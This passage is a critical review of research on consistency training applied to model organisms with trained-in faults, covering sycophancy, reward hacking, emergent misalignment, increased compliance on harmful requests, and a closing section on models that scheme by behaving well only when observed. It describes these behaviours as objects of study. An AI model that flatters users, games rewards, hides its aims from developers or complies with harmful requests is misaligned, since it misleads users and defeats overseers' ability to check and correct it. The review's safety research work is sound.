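The distribution-shift explanation is also incomplete, because a divergence measures how far the pseudo-labels are from the model's usual output but not in which direction. In one test, the researchers replaced half of the pseudo-labels with responses from another model. With responses from the original 8-billion-parameter model, which lacked the fault, the reduction in reward hacking rose from 19.5% to 39.0%. With responses from the larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the reduction fell from 24.9% to 2.4%. Neither source had the induced fault, yet they had opposite effects. Counting how many pseudo-labels were faulty would be a more direct check. If an organism agrees with wrong answers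 78% of the time and 85% of its pseudo-labels do, training on them should make it more sycophantic.

### Why ACT and BCT raised sycophancy here

ACT and BCT made ordinary models less sycophantic in Irpan and colleagues' experiments, but made the model organisms more sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the training target, which comes from the plain prompt. An ordinary model usually responds well to that prompt, so training extends the good behaviour to other prompts. A sycophantic organism's response to the plain prompt may already be sycophantic, in which case training extends the sycophancy.

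The explanation makes sense in general but fits the paper's own example poorly. In that example, the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without suggesting an answer, so the model has nothing to agree with. For the explanation to hold, the model would have to respond with praise and confirmation anyway. That could happen, because it was trained ten times on each of about 20 examples and its sycophantic responses followed a rigid template. Counting the plain questions that received such responses would show whether it did.

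Gautam and colleagues provide better evidence that the target matters, using BCT on models with a different induced fault. They first fine-tuned three models on harmful data with a system prompt describing the bad behaviour, for example that the model writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful. This technique, called inoculation prompting, keeps the fault from appearing in ordinary use, but the fault returns when the prompt is restored. The researchers then applied BCT, using as targets the sound responses the models gave without the prompt. Misaligned responses fell to nearly zero with the prompt and stayed at nearly zero without it.

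Harsher prompts still had some effect. Replying to a question about their post *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, Gautam and Shah report that a "malicious evil" prompt made the original models misaligned in about 60% of cases. After inoculation prompting and consistency training, the rate was 11–17%. Here, BCT removed most of a fault that researchers had trained in, because the model still behaved well on the plain prompt.

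The large effects of ACT and BCT in Africa and Mani's study may also be due to damage to the models' general abilities. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%, models averaged 28.2% after ACT and 25.7% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the pseudo-label methods. A badly damaged model might stop cheating because it can no longer do the tasks. It might also look sycophantic, because the judge could only record a response as agreeing with the user or correcting them.

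The paper's figures for general ability conflict, so it is unclear how much damage the training did. Another table lists an average of 24.9% for Mistral 7B over 100 runs, which is inconsistent with the figure of about 52% for every pseudo-label method. Until someone resolves this, the roughly 50-point reductions in reward hacking are weak evidence that ACT and BCT repair a model.

### Whether stable faults grow and brittle ones disappear

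Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens faults that are stable when the prompt or sampling method changes, and weakens brittle ones. Sycophancy would be stable because agreeing with the user works in almost any conversation, while reward hacking would be brittle because each trick works on only one kind of task.

To test this, they compared the pseudo-labels that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 70B Instruct produced for the same prompts. The two models' responses diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this test compares two models of different sizes, whereas the hypothesis is about one model under varying conditions. Also, the sycophancy prompts are all divisor problems with short, similar responses, while the reward-hacking tasks range from writing code to choosing a grader. Responses would probably diverge more on the reward-hacking tasks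 even if neither model had a fault.

Emergent misalignment is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The paper defines it as coherent misbehaviour, which should make it stable, but it fell more often than any other fault, and the paper's conclusion groups it with the brittle faults. Without a measure of stability from before training, almost any result could fit the hypothesis, because a fault that grew would count as stable and one that shrank would count as brittle.

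In ten pseudo-label runs for each fault on the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking never fell. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten runs, by 22.2 points on average. Sycophancy fell in four runs but rose by 8.2 points on average across the ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make reward hacking stable. That is plausible, but the ten runs for each fault apply five methods to only two model organisms, so one unusual organism could account for half of the results.

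A re-analysis of emergent misalignment tested whether the most serious faults survive the training. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and a score below 30 originally counted as misaligned. With a cut-off of 40, the rate of misaligned responses fell by an average of 6.7 percentage points, but with a cut-off of 20 it fell by only 1.6. The paper takes this as a sign that deeply rooted misalignment stays largely intact. But fewer responses score below 20 to begin with, so the same proportional reduction would also be smaller in percentage points.

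In the re-analysis, the fault decreased in at least 96% of 75 runs at every cut-off. In the main results, it decreased in only 61% of 110 runs with the same kinds of method, and the paper does not explain the difference. The choice of cut-off therefore has little effect on the result, which seems to depend heavily on the choice of runs or starting measurements.

The conference page lists the paper under an earlier title, *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*. The claim in that title has better support than the general rule about stable and brittle faults.

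### More compliance with harmful requests

The researchers also ran StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests on which lower scores are safer. The organisms' average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. None of the four induced faults involved training the models to comply with such requests, so this is an unintended side effect.

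An appendix describes the same rise as an improvement in safety, apparently because it treats higher scores as safer. It counts 46.5% of runs as both reducing the induced fault and improving safety. But higher scores mean more compliance with harmful requests, so in these runs the induced fault fell while compliance rose. A developer who tested only for the induced fault would have missed the rise in compliance.

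The cause is uncertain because StrongREJECT gives low scores to useless responses as well as refusals, and the narrow training in the first phase may have left the organisms unable to write many useful responses. If so, some of the rise could come from recovering that ability. StrongREJECT scores for the greedy self-training models would show whether any further fine-tuning on the model's own output has this effect.

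### What later work adds

As of early October 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated the experiments. The closest follow-up is *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026). Gupta has also written papers with Africa. The study used BCT, ACT, AttCT and rate matching to train Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same questions, but the models had no induced faults.

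All four methods made the models less likely to follow a user's suggestion, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. On questions that a model got wrong by itself, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues then tried BCT targets that took the correct answer into account. This preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions, but also more of the influence of wrong ones.

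The effect of training also depended on where the suggestion appeared. Every suggestion in the training data came before the question. When the researchers tested the models with the suggestion at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect, and BCT made Llama slightly worse than before training. Varying the position of the suggestions in training made BCT work better when the suggestion came at the end, but it halved Llama's improvement when the suggestion came at the beginning.

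Gupta and colleagues also looked at the attention heads, the parts of an attention block that determine which tokens the model draws on. A few carry the suggestion to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values on the prompt without the suggestion corrected 60–91% of the errors that remained after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The pathway behind the fault was therefore still in use, although the fault had become less common.

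Africa and Mani's experiments measured how often a fault appeared on fixed tests, but a fault that appears less often may still return under other conditions. For example, inoculated models misbehaved again once the researchers restored a system prompt.

The follow-up also repeated the comparison with self-training. In Gemma, fine-tuning on the model's own answers without any suggestions achieved about two thirds of BCT's reduction on the main test. Some of the apparent effect of consistency training therefore came from fine-tuning on self-generated text, as in the study of model organisms. In Llama, however, the same control made the model more likely to follow suggestions.

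### A stronger habit or a new goal

Africa and Mani trained the model to be sycophantic before consistency training increased its sycophancy, and they excluded any run in which the first phase failed to produce a fault. The result is therefore evidence that consistency training can make an existing tendency more frequent. It does not show that the training can create a tendency, and showing that would require applying the same methods to copies without a fault. The rise on StrongREJECT comes closest, but greater compliance with other people's harmful requests is not a goal of the model's own.

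Sycophancy on these tests doesn't clearly reflect a goal either. A model that confirms a wrong divisor may just have learned a standard response to users who propose an answer. To show that approval is its goal, researchers would have to find it using different means to win approval in different situations, including some where agreeing with the user doesn't work.

Reward hacking is more like a goal, because the model gets a high score by whatever trick the task allows. Its rise in the larger models is the most worrying result about unintended goals, though it comes from only two organisms. A useful follow-up would train many more large organisms on some of the tricks and test them on others. If consistency training made the models better at finding new tricks, it would have strengthened something broader than the tricks they had learned.

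Africa and Mani did not test scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers to pursue them later. They expect scheming to be a coherent, goal-directed fault, so under their hypothesis consistency training would strengthen it. An experiment would need a model organism that behaves well when it believes it is being observed and pursues a hidden aim otherwise. The result would depend heavily on the choice of plain prompt, which sets the target behaviour for BCT. Training towards the observed behaviour could either eliminate the hidden aim or only conceal it, while training towards the unobserved behaviour would teach the model to pursue the aim openly.
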